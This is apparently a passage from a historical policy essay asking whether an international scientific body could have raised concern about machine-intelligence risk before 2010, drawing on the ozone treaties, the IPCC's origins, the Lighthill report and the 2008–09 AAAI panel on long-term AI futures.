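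Richard Benedick was the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In his 1991 book on the negotiations, which Franz quotes, he called the role of science "indispensable" and argued that governments could not have reached the agreement any earlier, largely because scientists had not yet agreed. But he also wrote that the best scientists and the most advanced technology had to come together in a cooperative effort "to build an international scientific consensus". Someone had to organise that effort, so the host matters here too.

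### What follows for the years before 2010

None of these writers made the argument about machine intelligence, but it can be put together from their claims.

1. Acting against a danger costs a government something now.
2. To judge whether the cost is worth paying, the government needs to know how much harm the action would prevent. It can't know that without a reliable account of cause and effect.
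3. If experts disagree about cause and effect, each government can listen to the ones whose advice suits it.
4. An assessment body reports what experts know. If they have not reached agreement, it has no agreed finding to report.
5. Before 2010, AI researchers had no agreed account of whether machines would surpass people, when this might happen or what would follow. Experts were already divided about the danger in 1972.
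6. A body set up in those years would therefore have had nothing to transmit that could have moved governments.

Haas's account of expert advice strengthens the argument. He held that governments want experts to describe a physical or social process, its links with other processes and the likely results of acting on it, rather than merely guess whether a particular event will happen. Good's intelligence explosion was a process, but nobody had observed it, and nobody could say with authority which measures would slow it down or make it safer. An official who asked about human-level AI would mostly have received opinions about whether and when it would arrive.

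Those who wrote the warnings also met only part of Haas's definition. By the 2000s, Bostrom and Yudkowsky shared a concern for humanity's survival and broadly similar beliefs about how a machine might threaten it. But they relied on philosophical argument, while most AI researchers judged ideas by whether a program worked. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also lacked the recognised expertise that makes officials listen. Haas counted 118 countries that had created agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982, so climate scientists could find colleagues inside government, whereas no ministry was responsible for machine-intelligence risk.

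Two of the steps are weaker than they look. Cooper and Krasner were explaining why states cooperate through common quarantine rules or a treaty. The question here is whether a host would have advanced concern, and an issue can reach an agenda long before anyone agrees on a remedy. Governments can also fund research into a danger because they don't understand it.

The fourth step assumes that disagreement is not worth reporting. Yudkowsky and colleagues' reasoning in 2010 did not depend on certainty, and by that reasoning a report that experts were divided would have been grounds to look further. Ministers don't always think like that, but they have acted on some dangers before the evidence was complete.

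### Agreements that came before the proof

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. UNEP set up a programme to protect the ozone layer in 1977. The historian of science Maureen Christie quotes a 1993 judgement that the only consensus in 1978 was that CFCs were "a potentially serious, but as yet unconfirmed, danger". Scientists had at first taken the warning very seriously, but measurements of the ozone layer did not clearly confirm it.

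Governments signed the Vienna convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the fear that the discovery caused around the world, but that fear came too late to have prompted the convention. WMO published a large international assessment of the ozone layer in 1986, and the Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the hole.

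Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that perhaps the most extraordinary thing about the Montreal Protocol was that it imposed substantial short-term costs to protect people "against speculative future dangers". Four years earlier, he had told the American Physical Society that the depletion of the ozone layer was "theorized, derided, hotly debated, and ultimately proven true". Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with a rule that governments wait for proof. They are consistent with his book if the consensus he had in mind was about the risk and not about damage already done.

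Some scholars reject the usual lesson of the ozone story. *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) disputes the assumptions that science drives policy and that governments needed a single international assessment to give them "one voice" from science. If this criticism is right, both the consensus view and the view that a host creates concern give scientific advice too much credit for what governments did.

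In climate change, too, governments created an institution, the IPCC, before scientists had shown that human emissions had caused the warming already observed. When the panel was created in 1988, scientists broadly agreed on how greenhouse gases warm the planet and on a range for how much. In its first report, in 1990, the panel was certain that human activities were adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere and that this would lead to further warming. But it found that the warming so far, though broadly consistent with the models, was no larger than natural variation could produce, and it did not expect unequivocal detection of the human effect for a decade or more.

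The sanitary conferences began with even less agreement. Governments sent delegates to Paris because people were dying and ships were losing money, but the delegates had no reason to accept one another's rules.

| Case | What governments did | What scientists had agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Cholera, 1851 | Held a conference, with no widespread commitment | Not how the disease spread |
| Ozone, March 1985 | Signed a convention with few obligations | CFCs were a serious possible danger, but measurements had not clearly confirmed it |
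| Ozone, September 1987 | Agreed to limit CFCs | More about how CFCs destroy ozone, but not what had caused the Antarctic hole |
| Climate, 1988 | Created the IPCC | How the gases cause warming and a likely range, but not that people had caused the warming so far |

These cases rule out the strict version of the consensus view, because governments acted before there was proof and, in 1851, before there was a shared theory. A looser version still fits, in which governments needed more agreement to accept expensive obligations than to hold a meeting, sign a framework or set up a panel.

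On that version of the view, an assessment of machine-intelligence risk would have been easily achievable, since it would have cost a host little and committed governments to nothing. The absence of consensus explains the lack of a treaty on machine intelligence before 2010, but not the lack of a conference.

Even so, expert opinion mattered more for machines than it had for cholera. People could see that cholera was killing them, but damage to the ozone layer and most of the warming were invisible, so governments depended on researchers to learn that there was any danger. Specialists in both fields at least agreed that the danger was serious enough to investigate. AI researchers as a group are not known to have agreed on even that before 2010. A host could still have held its conference, but the participants would first have had to discuss whether the subject deserved one.

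### When a body helps to make the consensus

Some scholars reject the question of whether the institution or the consensus comes first. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and government, uses the word "co-production" for the way knowledge and political institutions shape each other. Clark Miller applied the idea to climate change, arguing that scientists' picture of the climate as a single global system developed alongside the new international bodies that dealt with it, and that each made the other more credible.

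The IPCC is the main example. Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, credits the panel with bringing a good deal of order to knowledge about the climate and with organising scientists until they spoke with nearly one voice. Bolin, its first chairman, wanted this from the start. He thought the public picture of climate science in 1988 was "chaos". Hulme also observes that reaching a consensus can create a new epistemic community as well as strengthen an old one. On this account, a host institution need not wait for Haas's network of recognised experts, because its meetings can help create one.

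The panel does this through routine work in which groups of authors review the same literature and negotiate how to describe it. Government representatives and scientists then go through each summary for policy makers line by line. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that authors who cannot agree use fixed terms for their uncertainty, tied to numerical ranges of likelihood. Specialists from distant fields thus learn to express their doubts in the same terms, even when they still disagree.

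It is harder to show that the panel changed what scientists believed. Hulme concedes that there has been little systematic study of how the IPCC reaches its consensus. He cites 1998 work by van der Sluijs and colleagues, which found that the panel's estimate of warming had "anchored" the policy debate. The estimate gave governments a fixed point of reference, but the IPCC had inherited the range from the 1979 Charney report.

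Consensus also has drawbacks. Hulme describes a dispute over the panel's 2007 estimates of sea-level rise. The climate scientist James Hansen thought them too conservative because they left out new and uncertain work on how ice sheets move. Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainties more than they needed agreement. The problem is worse for a danger that people fear mainly because of its worst case, since experts are least likely to agree about that case.

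The philosopher Boaz Miller, whose conditions Hulme reports, holds that a consensus is a sign of knowledge only if the people who reach it share standards of evidence, come from varied social backgrounds and have different lines of evidence that seem to converge. For machine intelligence, a good host could have invited varied people and, over several meetings, helped them settle on definitions and standards, which AI researchers and the people giving the warnings badly needed. But it couldn't have made the evidence converge. Before 2010, the case for concern consisted mainly of related arguments about what a very capable machine would do, and there were no systems on which anyone could test them directly.

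A host might still have given researchers a reason to work on the question. Bommasani remarks that there has been little demand for consensus among AI researchers, because little of practical importance depended on it. That was at least as true in 1975 or 2005. A respected organisation that asked for an answer, and promised to ask again in five years, would have given researchers more incentive to seek consensus. But it might not have changed their answer, and the middle position gives no reason to think that working on the question together would have made them more worried.

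### Current arguments over an IPCC for AI

The same dispute recurs in proposals for a scientific panel on AI. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, modelled partly on the IPCC. One reason they gave for creating it was that experts disagreed about the risks, including whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. Without a common view, they argued, governments would find it hard to act together before harm occurred.

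Ho and colleagues also gave disagreement as a reason a commission might fail. They noted that it would have relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI to assess, whereas a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 scientific papers. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, no robust discipline like climate science would protect the findings from political interests. They judged the aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that a commission could build scientific consensus effectively, especially if it tried to represent many countries.

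If the literature was thin in 2023, it was far thinner in 2005 and thinner still in 1975. The comparison with 14,000 papers is harsh, though, because the IPCC had been working for three decades by then, and the 1980 meeting at Villach had much less to draw on. Ho and colleagues also suggested that when the research is missing, a body could organise conferences, publish research agendas and write a common framework of concepts, as the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity has done. Those tasks don't depend on an existing consensus, and a host could have taken them on before 2010.

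*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, is closer to the consensus view. It calls shared scientific understanding "a necessary precondition for progress" on climate change, biodiversity and radiation. But this refers to progress in policy, and the panels themselves often came before the shared understanding. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) traces this kind of panel back to the committee on atomic radiation that the UN General Assembly set up in 1955 to evaluate the evidence. Governments created that committee to supply the understanding.

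Pouget and colleagues also see political value in the process of reaching agreement, regardless of the report's content, because the officials who take part go on to other negotiations. They therefore recommend two reports. A UN process with deep government involvement would produce one in cycles of several years, and independent scientists would produce a narrower annual report on the most advanced systems. The first resembles the IPCC and the second resembles Villach, but both would run at the same time.

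By then, governments had tried something like the narrower report. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government, supported by 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a review of the science on risks from advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, led it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in early 2025, and a second edition in 2026. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN had representatives on an advisory panel, whose members could record dissent. The Irish representative did so, objecting that the interim version was too negative in tone.

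The report did not have to settle the experts' disagreements. In the 2025 edition, some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of AI in the next several years, some considered it likely, and others considered it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. Bommasani therefore treats the report as a synthesis of evidence, and argues that no organisation yet has a real process for forming consensus on AI policy. He would give the task to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which has met since the 1980s.

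The report shows that a scientific assessment need not wait for scientific consensus. Governments commissioned it while experts disagreed about the most serious risks, and it still gave them plenty of information. A host in 1975 or 2005 could have asked for the same kind of document, setting out the disagreements and the reasons for each position. It would have been much shorter, but the objection that such a body would have had nothing to transmit is mistaken.

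The case cannot show that anyone would have asked for such a document before 2010, or that governments would have taken notice. Pouget and colleagues attribute the momentum behind the 2023 report to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which created a new sense of urgency about advanced AI. They trace an earlier body, the Global Partnership on AI, to 2018. It had 28 member countries and the EU, and was created partly to build a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks. It produced research on a range of AI issues, but they do not say it created similar urgency. The urgency after ChatGPT looks more like the result of Haas's shock than of a host, although the partnership covered much more than machines escaping human control.

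The sponsors of the 2023 report were also worried before they commissioned it, so the report can't have caused their concern. Commissioning it also didn't keep every government focused on the danger. Bommasani contrasts what two American vice presidents said at AI summits. In 2023, Kamala Harris spoke of the full spectrum of AI risk, including threats to humanity. In 2025, at the summit for which Bengio's team had prepared the full report, J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

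## The view that governments create such bodies for their own reasons

The change of government in the United States between Harris's speech and Vance's probably explains more of the difference between them than anything scientists found in the meantime. The third answer rests on a similar idea, that states create an intergovernmental body when it suits them. On this view, even if scientists agree and an agency is eager to act as host, governments won't create the body unless they have a use for its results.

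The best evidence is the creation of the IPCC, because people who took part have described the bargaining. Most of it happened in Washington.

### How the Americans arrived at a panel

After the 1985 Villach conference, Tolba wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging the United States to act on climate change. Hecht and Tirpak (1995), in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, trace the IPCC back to that letter. Both worked for the Environmental Protection Agency and call their account "decidedly a U.S. perspective", so it may overstate their agency's role.

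Federal agencies debated the reply during 1986 on the policy board of the National Climate Program. Most opposed negotiating a climate treaty. Senior officials thought the evidence for warming was too contradictory and incomplete to justify policies that would probably be expensive. The Department of Energy insisted that the Villach report was inadequate because government officials had not prepared it. The EPA and the State Department, which had worked together on the ozone agreements, supported a treaty. They suggested that governments prepare their own international scientific assessment.

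Agrawala suspects that the Department of Energy also had a more ordinary grievance, because the climate assessment it was preparing during the Villach meetings had competed with the international one for many of the same scientists. Some worked on both, while others preferred the international one. Department officials tried to promote their assessment at the 1985 conference, with limited success. Requiring future assessments to include government experts would prevent the department from being left out again.

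Doing nothing would have been awkward too, because a group of senators that included Al Gore was pressing the White House to act. In June 1986, the senators also asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence, saying that published reports had left them "deeply disturbed".

The agencies settled on recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The Department of Energy would get its official experts, and the White House could put off any decision while governments studied the problem. The EPA and the State Department would get an international process that made a later treaty more likely. Hecht and Tirpak acknowledge that some agencies simply wanted to "buy time". Others were thinking of the scientific assessment of the ozone layer, which had helped build support for the Montreal Protocol.

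US officials also had doubts about Tolba himself. According to Agrawala, he had alienated American allies in Latin America during the ozone negotiations, and the officials did not want him to have as much control over climate as he had had over ozone. Making WMO a joint sponsor would limit his influence. They also had little faith in the hosts' advisory group, whose six members one observer compared to private consultants working for the heads of the three organisations.

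Other governments went along with the proposal, partly because the United States was the UN's largest financial contributor. They also had more at stake than with ozone, since action on climate change would affect how every country used energy and land. Usher told Agrawala that "politics caught up with ozone, climate change was born in politics".

An account like this can easily become circular, because anyone can say of an existing body that governments must have wanted it. The American case partly avoids this problem because the motives are specific, different agencies had opposite ones, and researchers can look for similar motives where no panel appeared.

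### Control of scientists or education of officials

Scholars disagree about the purpose of the IPCC. According to Skodvin, Haas and McCabe (2001) argue that the United States wanted more control over the process, especially over any discussion of what governments should do. In 1988 there was no political body for climate negotiations, so that discussion took place within the IPCC. An American chaired its working group on policy responses, and Haas and McCabe say the United States used this position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent.

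Hecht and Tirpak show how much chairing a working group mattered. The American science agencies wanted their country to lead the group on climate science, while the State Department and the EPA wanted the one on policy, and settling the question took hours of debate at home and abroad. When the policy group met in Washington in 1990, a White House lawyer and an assistant attorney general gave a "Saturday Seminar" on counting all greenhouse gases together. This method would let a country claim credit for reducing chemicals that the Montreal Protocol already required it to cut. The European Community disliked the idea, but it became central to the American position in the treaty talks.

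Oppenheimer also thinks control was a motive. William Nitze, a State Department official, wrote to him some years later that the activities of Oppenheimer's group had played a significant part in the decision to support the panel. Oppenheimer suspects that the Reagan administration expected most scientists to take years to reach a conclusion, and then to express it badly. Weart (2013), in *Creating the IPCC*, argues that the administration feared more strong statements from independent scientists like those at Toronto. He writes that requiring every participating government to agree to the panel's conclusions should have been a "recipe for paralysis", and perhaps was meant to be.

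The dates don't fully support either man's account. The WMO's Executive Council had asked for the mechanism before Oppenheimer's colleagues held their policy workshops and before the Toronto conference. Those events can at most help explain why the United States kept supporting the idea afterwards.

The other interpretation, which Ripert gave Agrawala, is that the IPCC taught officials about the problem. Weart agrees that it educated many of them, and thinks the strict rules made its conclusions very hard to dismiss. Hecht and Tirpak credit the panel's first scientific report with starting the negotiations that led to the climate convention, which 154 states signed in 1992. Oppenheimer calls that treaty an unintended consequence of American support for the panel. Skodvin thinks even the American-led policy group had an advantage, because it gave governments somewhere to argue before formal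 talks began and may have protected the scientists from some of the political pressure.

Governments could have created the panel to slow things down and then learned from it anyway, but the learning was uneven. Hughes notes in *Governments* that only 30 countries sent delegates to the first session. The panel now has 195 member countries. About half regularly send someone to its sessions, and about a quarter take an active part. Hughes counted contributions from the floor at a 2010 session in South Korea and found that ten countries made 64 per cent of them.

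Governments have also kept trying to influence the panel. In 2002 its chairman, Robert Watson, failed to win a second term. The United States opposed him because he advocated action on climate change, although many members also felt that it was a developing country's turn to hold the post. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* reports that in December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over that year's climate negotiations, claimed that there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels. According to the paper, it could do so partly by relying on the IPCC's latest report.

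Both interpretations assume that governments already had a reason to attend. Governments don't need to control scientists whom nobody listens to, and a panel can't educate officials whose ministries see no point in sending them.

### What could have made governments want a panel on machines?

None of these writers discusses machine intelligence, so applying the American story to it is an inference. Several things pushed the US government towards a panel. The head of a UN agency had written a letter that needed an answer, and he wanted a treaty that might be very expensive. Federal agencies disagreed about how to respond, and members of Congress were paying attention.

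The warnings about machine intelligence put no such pressure on governments, which could ignore them without political damage. Governments did not need to delay a decision, because nobody with influence was asking them to do anything expensive.

The IPCC's origins suggest that officials may be more willing to create a scientific panel when scientists have become a nuisance to them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not a nuisance to any ministry. A larger and more vocal movement might have been, and governments might then have set up a panel to take control of the subject away from it. But such a movement would already have made the danger a public issue, so the panel could hardly be credited with that.

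Governments might also have wanted a panel for reasons unrelated to the warnings, such as worries about jobs, weapons or falling behind other countries. They were certainly interested in AI in the 1980s.

### Government money for AI in the 1980s

In *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1986), Robert Trappl, an AI researcher at the University of Vienna, described an "explosion of growth" in spending on AI research. He listed the funding for the main public programmes in US dollars.

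| Programme | Sum | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, established in 1981 | $45 million for three years | A new generation of computer systems |
| US Department of Defense | $600 million requested | Military research, mostly in AI |
| Britain's Alvey programme | Equivalent of $300 million | Four main research areas, one of them AI |
| West German programme | $50 million | Pattern recognition and knowledge processing |
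| European Community's ESPRIT, launched in spring 1984 | $1.5 billion | Five areas of information technology; the largest, advanced information processing, included "machine intelligence" |

The sums cover different periods and purposes, so they do not show who spent the most on AI. But the order of events indicates that governments were watching one another closely and feared losing a race. According to Trappl, American companies responded to the Japanese project by founding a joint research corporation, which planned to spend $15 million a year for ten years on one project covering AI, computer design and databases. Britain had started its own programme, and West Germany "followed suit". Trappl wrote that politicians and civil servants were asking whether AI would bring a high return on the money invested.

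Climate research received much less. Hecht and Tirpak put American spending on carbon dioxide and climate at just over $20 million in 1984, divided among six agencies. The Defense Department's $600 million, if spread over five years, would have come to $120 million a year, about six times as much. Governments were already paying to develop machine intelligence, so a panel that asked whether success might be dangerous would have been questioning the governments' own investment.

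They might still have paid for such a study. Congress had authorised the research council's work on carbon dioxide in a law about fuels. A legislature with similar doubts about AI could have done the same, but the warnings before 2010 contained little beyond arguments for it to investigate.

Military rivalry would not necessarily have ruled out cooperation either, because a subject could begin as a military secret and still become one that countries studied together. In the early 1970s, for example, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid a team from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to model the climate. ARPA wanted more researchers to use its expensive new computer, and the team persuaded the agency that the United States needed to understand Soviet schemes that might alter the climate. ARPA classified the project as secret and called it "Nile Blue". The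 National Science Foundation took over the programme in 1975 and ran it as ordinary research.

AI would have been harder to share than climate models. A better climate model helped everyone who used it, at no loss to the country that built it. But many of the results AI programmes hoped for were products and weapons, whose value depended partly on competitors not having them. A panel could have avoided this difficulty by discussing only published work and general dangers, but governments would still have wondered what their experts might give away, or what rivals might learn from their experts' questions.

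Governments had no obvious new motive to create such a body in the 2000s. They still wanted more capable machines, and in 2004 the Pentagon's research agency was offering a prize for a driverless vehicle. The IPCC provided a model, but the United States had just opposed the re-election of its chairman. American officials who considered his advocacy a problem would have needed a good reason to create another panel like the IPCC.

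### The weather services

Climate scientists also benefited from organisations that governments had built to forecast the weather. The American Institute of Physics history describes international programmes that grew from the 1950s until they involved thousands of experts, most of whom studied daily weather and paid little attention to long-term changes in climate. Skodvin notes that in 1961 and 1962 the UN General Assembly agreed to use satellites for weather observation and asked WMO and ICSU to work together on the science. The two organisations launched a joint programme of atmospheric research in 1967.

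Governments had strong practical reasons to pay for work on climate. Hecht and Tirpak recall that in 1972 droughts reduced harvests in the Soviet Union, China, eastern Europe and Latin America, and grain prices rose sharply around the world. Two years later the Nixon administration set up a group to coordinate federal work on climate, and in 1978 President Carter signed a law creating a national climate programme. Officials were then worried mostly about cold winters and failed harvests, and many people expected the world to cool. But the offices, budgets and committees they created could also be used to address global warming when scientists raised it.

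Even the design of the IPCC drew partly on the weather programmes. Bo Döös, a Swedish meteorologist, helped to draft one of the American proposals. Agrawala says that Döös based it on a 1970s intergovernmental panel for a worldwide weather experiment. The US government never formally sent its proposal to WMO, partly because its representative there disliked the idea. WMO went ahead anyway, and on 25 March 1988 its Secretary-General wrote to ask member governments whether they wanted to be represented on the new panel.

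Nearly every government had a weather service that could deal with such a letter. Hughes finds that in developing countries the official contact for the IPCC is still more often in the weather service than in an environment or climate department.

AI had no comparable UN agency, treaty or network of stations sending in observations. A letter about machine intelligence might have gone to a ministry of industry in one country, a defence ministry in another and a university in a third, and in many countries no official would have known what to do with it. An agency monitoring the field would first have had to decide what belonged in it. Trappl mentions a survey at an international AI conference in 1983 that collected 143 different definitions of artificial intelligence.

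This is a serious difficulty, but governments could have overcome it if they had badly wanted a panel. States created UNEP in 1972 because they had become worried about the environment, and they could have set up a small secretariat for AI within a year or two. The weather services made a climate panel cheap and quick to organise, so governments with mixed motives could agree to it. Without an equivalent for AI, at least one government would have had to care enough to start from scratch.

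A sponsor before 2010 could have approached several existing organisations, at least three of which could have held a meeting of experts. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had held an international conference on information processing in Paris in 1959, and in 1998 it set up a commission on the ethics of science and technology. But the United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and did not return until 2003. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich market economies, had adopted guidelines on privacy and international data flows in 1980. Its members included most of the governments paying for large AI programmes, though not the Soviet Union, and it would probably have concentrated on growth and jobs. NATO's Science Committee had sponsored the 1968 conference in Garmisch, West Germany, that helped establish software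 engineering as a subject, so it had experience of bringing computer scientists together. But a military alliance was a poor choice for a question on which Soviet scientists also needed to be heard.

### A meeting without the governments

Most of these difficulties apply to an intergovernmental panel but not to a meeting of experts like the one at Villach in 1985. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky notes that the American government participants went there "without instructions", meaning that their government had not decided what it wanted from the conference. A private foundation paid for the workshops that followed in 1987. An international institute near Vienna hosted a study of AI's effects in the 1980s, with a grant from an Austrian ministry. Governments' lack of interest in a panel is therefore no reason to think that experts could not have met.

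The Villach example also weakens the claim that governments acted for reasons of their own. The American agencies debated a panel because Tolba had written to Shultz in response to the Villach recommendations. Some of the agencies' motives, such as protecting budgets and avoiding expensive rules, predated the conference. But the experts and their hosts forced governments to make a decision, even though governments chose the panel's form. To that extent, the view that a host creates concern still holds.

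It is less clear that the same sequence could have worked for machine intelligence. If experts had met in 1985, taken Good's argument seriously and persuaded the head of a UN agency to write to Shultz, the State Department would probably have consulted the Defense Department, which was asking for $600 million for research that was mostly about AI. It might also have consulted the Commerce Department, which had to consider Japanese competition. No agency had the kind of duty to argue the other side that the EPA had on climate. Without a disagreement between agencies, there would have been no need for a compromise, and Shultz might have sent only a polite reply.

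Agrawala's explanation of why no climate treaty followed directly from Villach also supports this view. He argues that by 1985 the science on climate was probably at least as strong as the science on ozone had been when governments signed the Vienna convention. But the experts at Villach came mostly from developed countries and represented only themselves. A group of influential governments already wanted a treaty before the negotiations on ozone and acid rain, and no such group existed for climate in 1985. If independent experts with that much evidence could not win governments over, a meeting on machine intelligence with far less evidence would have needed at least one influential government to take up its cause.

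A meeting of experts could more realistically have influenced its participants and the officials of the agency that invited them. Some AI researchers might have started work on the problem afterward, and the agency might have paid for a second meeting. Either would have advanced concern among scientists or international officials even if no government wanted a panel, provided that the experts at the meeting thought the danger was worth worrying about.

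## The view that a host would have endorsed the sceptics

Most established AI researchers in the 2000s do not seem to have thought the danger worth worrying about. A fair-minded host would have had to give them most of the seats. The fourth answer is that their doubts would then have become the official finding. Ministries could already ignore Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but after such an assessment they could have cited a panel of eminent scientists as their reason.

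The evidence for this view is more direct than the evidence from cholera or ozone, because two organisations commissioned reviews of AI that touched on machines surpassing people. Neither organisation was an international host of the kind imagined here, so applying the results to such a host is still an inference.

### Why researchers avoided talking about human-level AI

Many of the scientists at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the American meeting that founded the field, predicted that machines would be as intelligent as people within a generation. By the early 1970s such forecasts had become an embarrassment, and they were one reason the field lost its funding in Britain.

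The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. According to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council's head, Brian Flowers, wanted help deciding which to support. He asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill described the resulting *Lighthill Report* (1973) as a highly personal view, reached after two months of reading, conversation and correspondence.

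Lighthill found respectable progress in automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about the research meant to connect them, which consisted largely of building robots that could see, handle objects and solve everyday problems. These robots coped with coloured blocks on a table-top but not with the larger world. Lighthill blamed a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine the contents of a machine's store of knowledge grows far faster than the store itself. The programs that did well relied on detailed knowledge that people had put into them, and the best chess programs played only like experienced club amateurs. He concluded that a general-purpose program that could solve problems as people do seemed "as remote as ever".

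The council had not asked Lighthill whether intelligent machines would be dangerous, and he did not discuss it. But he knew of the forecasts behind the warnings. Good was one of about fifty people he consulted, and "able and respected scientists" had written to him about machines that might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill suggested comparing such forecasts with how earlier ones had turned out. In an official review, he thus treated a claim that Good saw as the start of a danger as evidence against the field's judgement. Lighthill also refused to consider anything beyond the end of the century, because he thought it too uncertain to guide decisions, so he would have excluded even a serious danger expected in 2030.

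The council published the report with replies, and in June 1973 the BBC filmed Lighthill debating his critics. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected that the work Lighthill had dismissed as a bridge was basic research into the general principles of intelligent behaviour. The replies did little good, and the government stopped supporting AI research at most British universities. The overview that introduces Lighthill's report online describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Lighthill may get too much of the blame, since he was partly reporting disappointment that researchers had confessed to him.

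Britain next attempted a large programme in 1982, with a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a new name that suggested useful products rather than machines as clever as people. These systems became part of the Alvey programme.

American researchers became cautious too. In 1984 some leading researchers warned businesses that enthusiasm for AI was out of control and could lead to disappointment. By the 1990s, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, the field had a reputation for vain promises. Researchers avoided the words "human level" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers", and concentrated on narrower problems where they could show results.

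Nils Nilsson, who had directed work on an early mobile robot, wrote in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that researchers had started out wanting programs with people's general problem-solving abilities but had turned to programs that were good at one specialised task. He thought they were about to return to the original goal. Around ten years later, in *Routes to the Summit*, he compared AI research to climbing a mountain. The climbers' equipment had proved so useful that many of them had left for "green valleys" to work on problems in biology, business and defence. This explanation is kinder than fear of ridicule, and it is probably true. Those who kept climbing thought it might take another fifty years or longer to reach the summit.

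In 2005 Nilsson published *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, whose title reflected the reaction he expected. He argued that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for (quoted in Brynjolfsson, 2022), and he called for a focused effort to build it. The stigma affected enthusiasts like Nilsson as much as people who were afraid, since both had to begin by claiming that such machines were possible. At about the same time, *Skeptic* magazine ran Peter Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, subtitled "The Futile Quest for Artificial Intelligence".

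A researcher with private worries therefore had good reason to keep quiet. Warning that human-level AI might be dangerous sounded much like the promises that had embarrassed the field. It might also put off funders, and fears about funding had already come up at an international meeting in 1972. In 2008, however, a respected host took up the subject.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The host was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US-based scientific society of AI researchers. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

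The terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, mention Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's writings on the singularity. Under them, the panel was to consider machines that matched or surpassed human abilities, respond to fears of losing control of them, and discuss whether researchers needed guidelines. It was also to address the "myths and potential realities" behind these anxieties, a phrase that left room for either conclusion. No real assessment before 2010 seems to have come closer to the imagined one, though no government or UN agency was waiting for the panel's results.

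The panel's 25 members, including the chairs, were leading researchers such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built the driverless car that won the Pentagon's desert race in 2005. Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, came closest to being an outsider. Nearly all the members worked in the United States or Canada, and none had written any of the main warnings. The members talked by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them met at Asilomar in California on 21–22 February 2009.

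That August the chairs summarised the discussions in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman 2009). The panel had worked in three subgroups, one of which appears to have changed its subject.

| Chair | Subject in AAAI's plan | Subject in the interim report | What the group discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| David McAllester | Pace, concerns, control, guidelines | Pace, concerns, control | The intelligence explosion, loss of control, rules for the behaviour of autonomous systems |
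| Milind Tambe | Potentially disruptive advances: their nature and timing | Shorter-term challenges | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, systems that can explain their reasoning, use by criminals and hostile governments |
| David Waltz | Ethical and legal challenges | Ethical and legal issues | Liability for costly mistakes, decisions about medical treatment or weapons, machines that imitate emotion |

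The change of subject in Tambe's group matters because the original subject was the part of the plan most directly concerned with when great changes might come. The chairs did not explain why the group changed it. Perhaps the members found they had nothing useful to say about dates, or perhaps they preferred problems they knew how to work on.

McAllester's group read earlier work on the intelligence explosion and was sceptical. It also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to turn attention to problems that people could act on sooner.

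Horvitz and Selman presented the disagreement as one between experts and everyone else. They attributed the radical views to futurists, science-fiction authors and popular films. The terms of reference had identified Good as a statistician, but the chairs did not mention him in the interim report. A reader new to the subject would not have guessed that the idea came from a scientist who had worked with Turing.

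The chairs also left out the scientists' reasons for feeling comfortable, although the group had recommended sharing them. The nearest thing to an argument is a remark that AI researchers themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a fair reason to doubt that the danger is near, but it does not refute Good's view that progress would speed up.

Even so, the members wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce unexpected behaviour. Some also asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and thought that technical work could show how likely its different versions were. It is awkward to tell the public that an intelligence explosion is unlikely when the term still needs a better definition.

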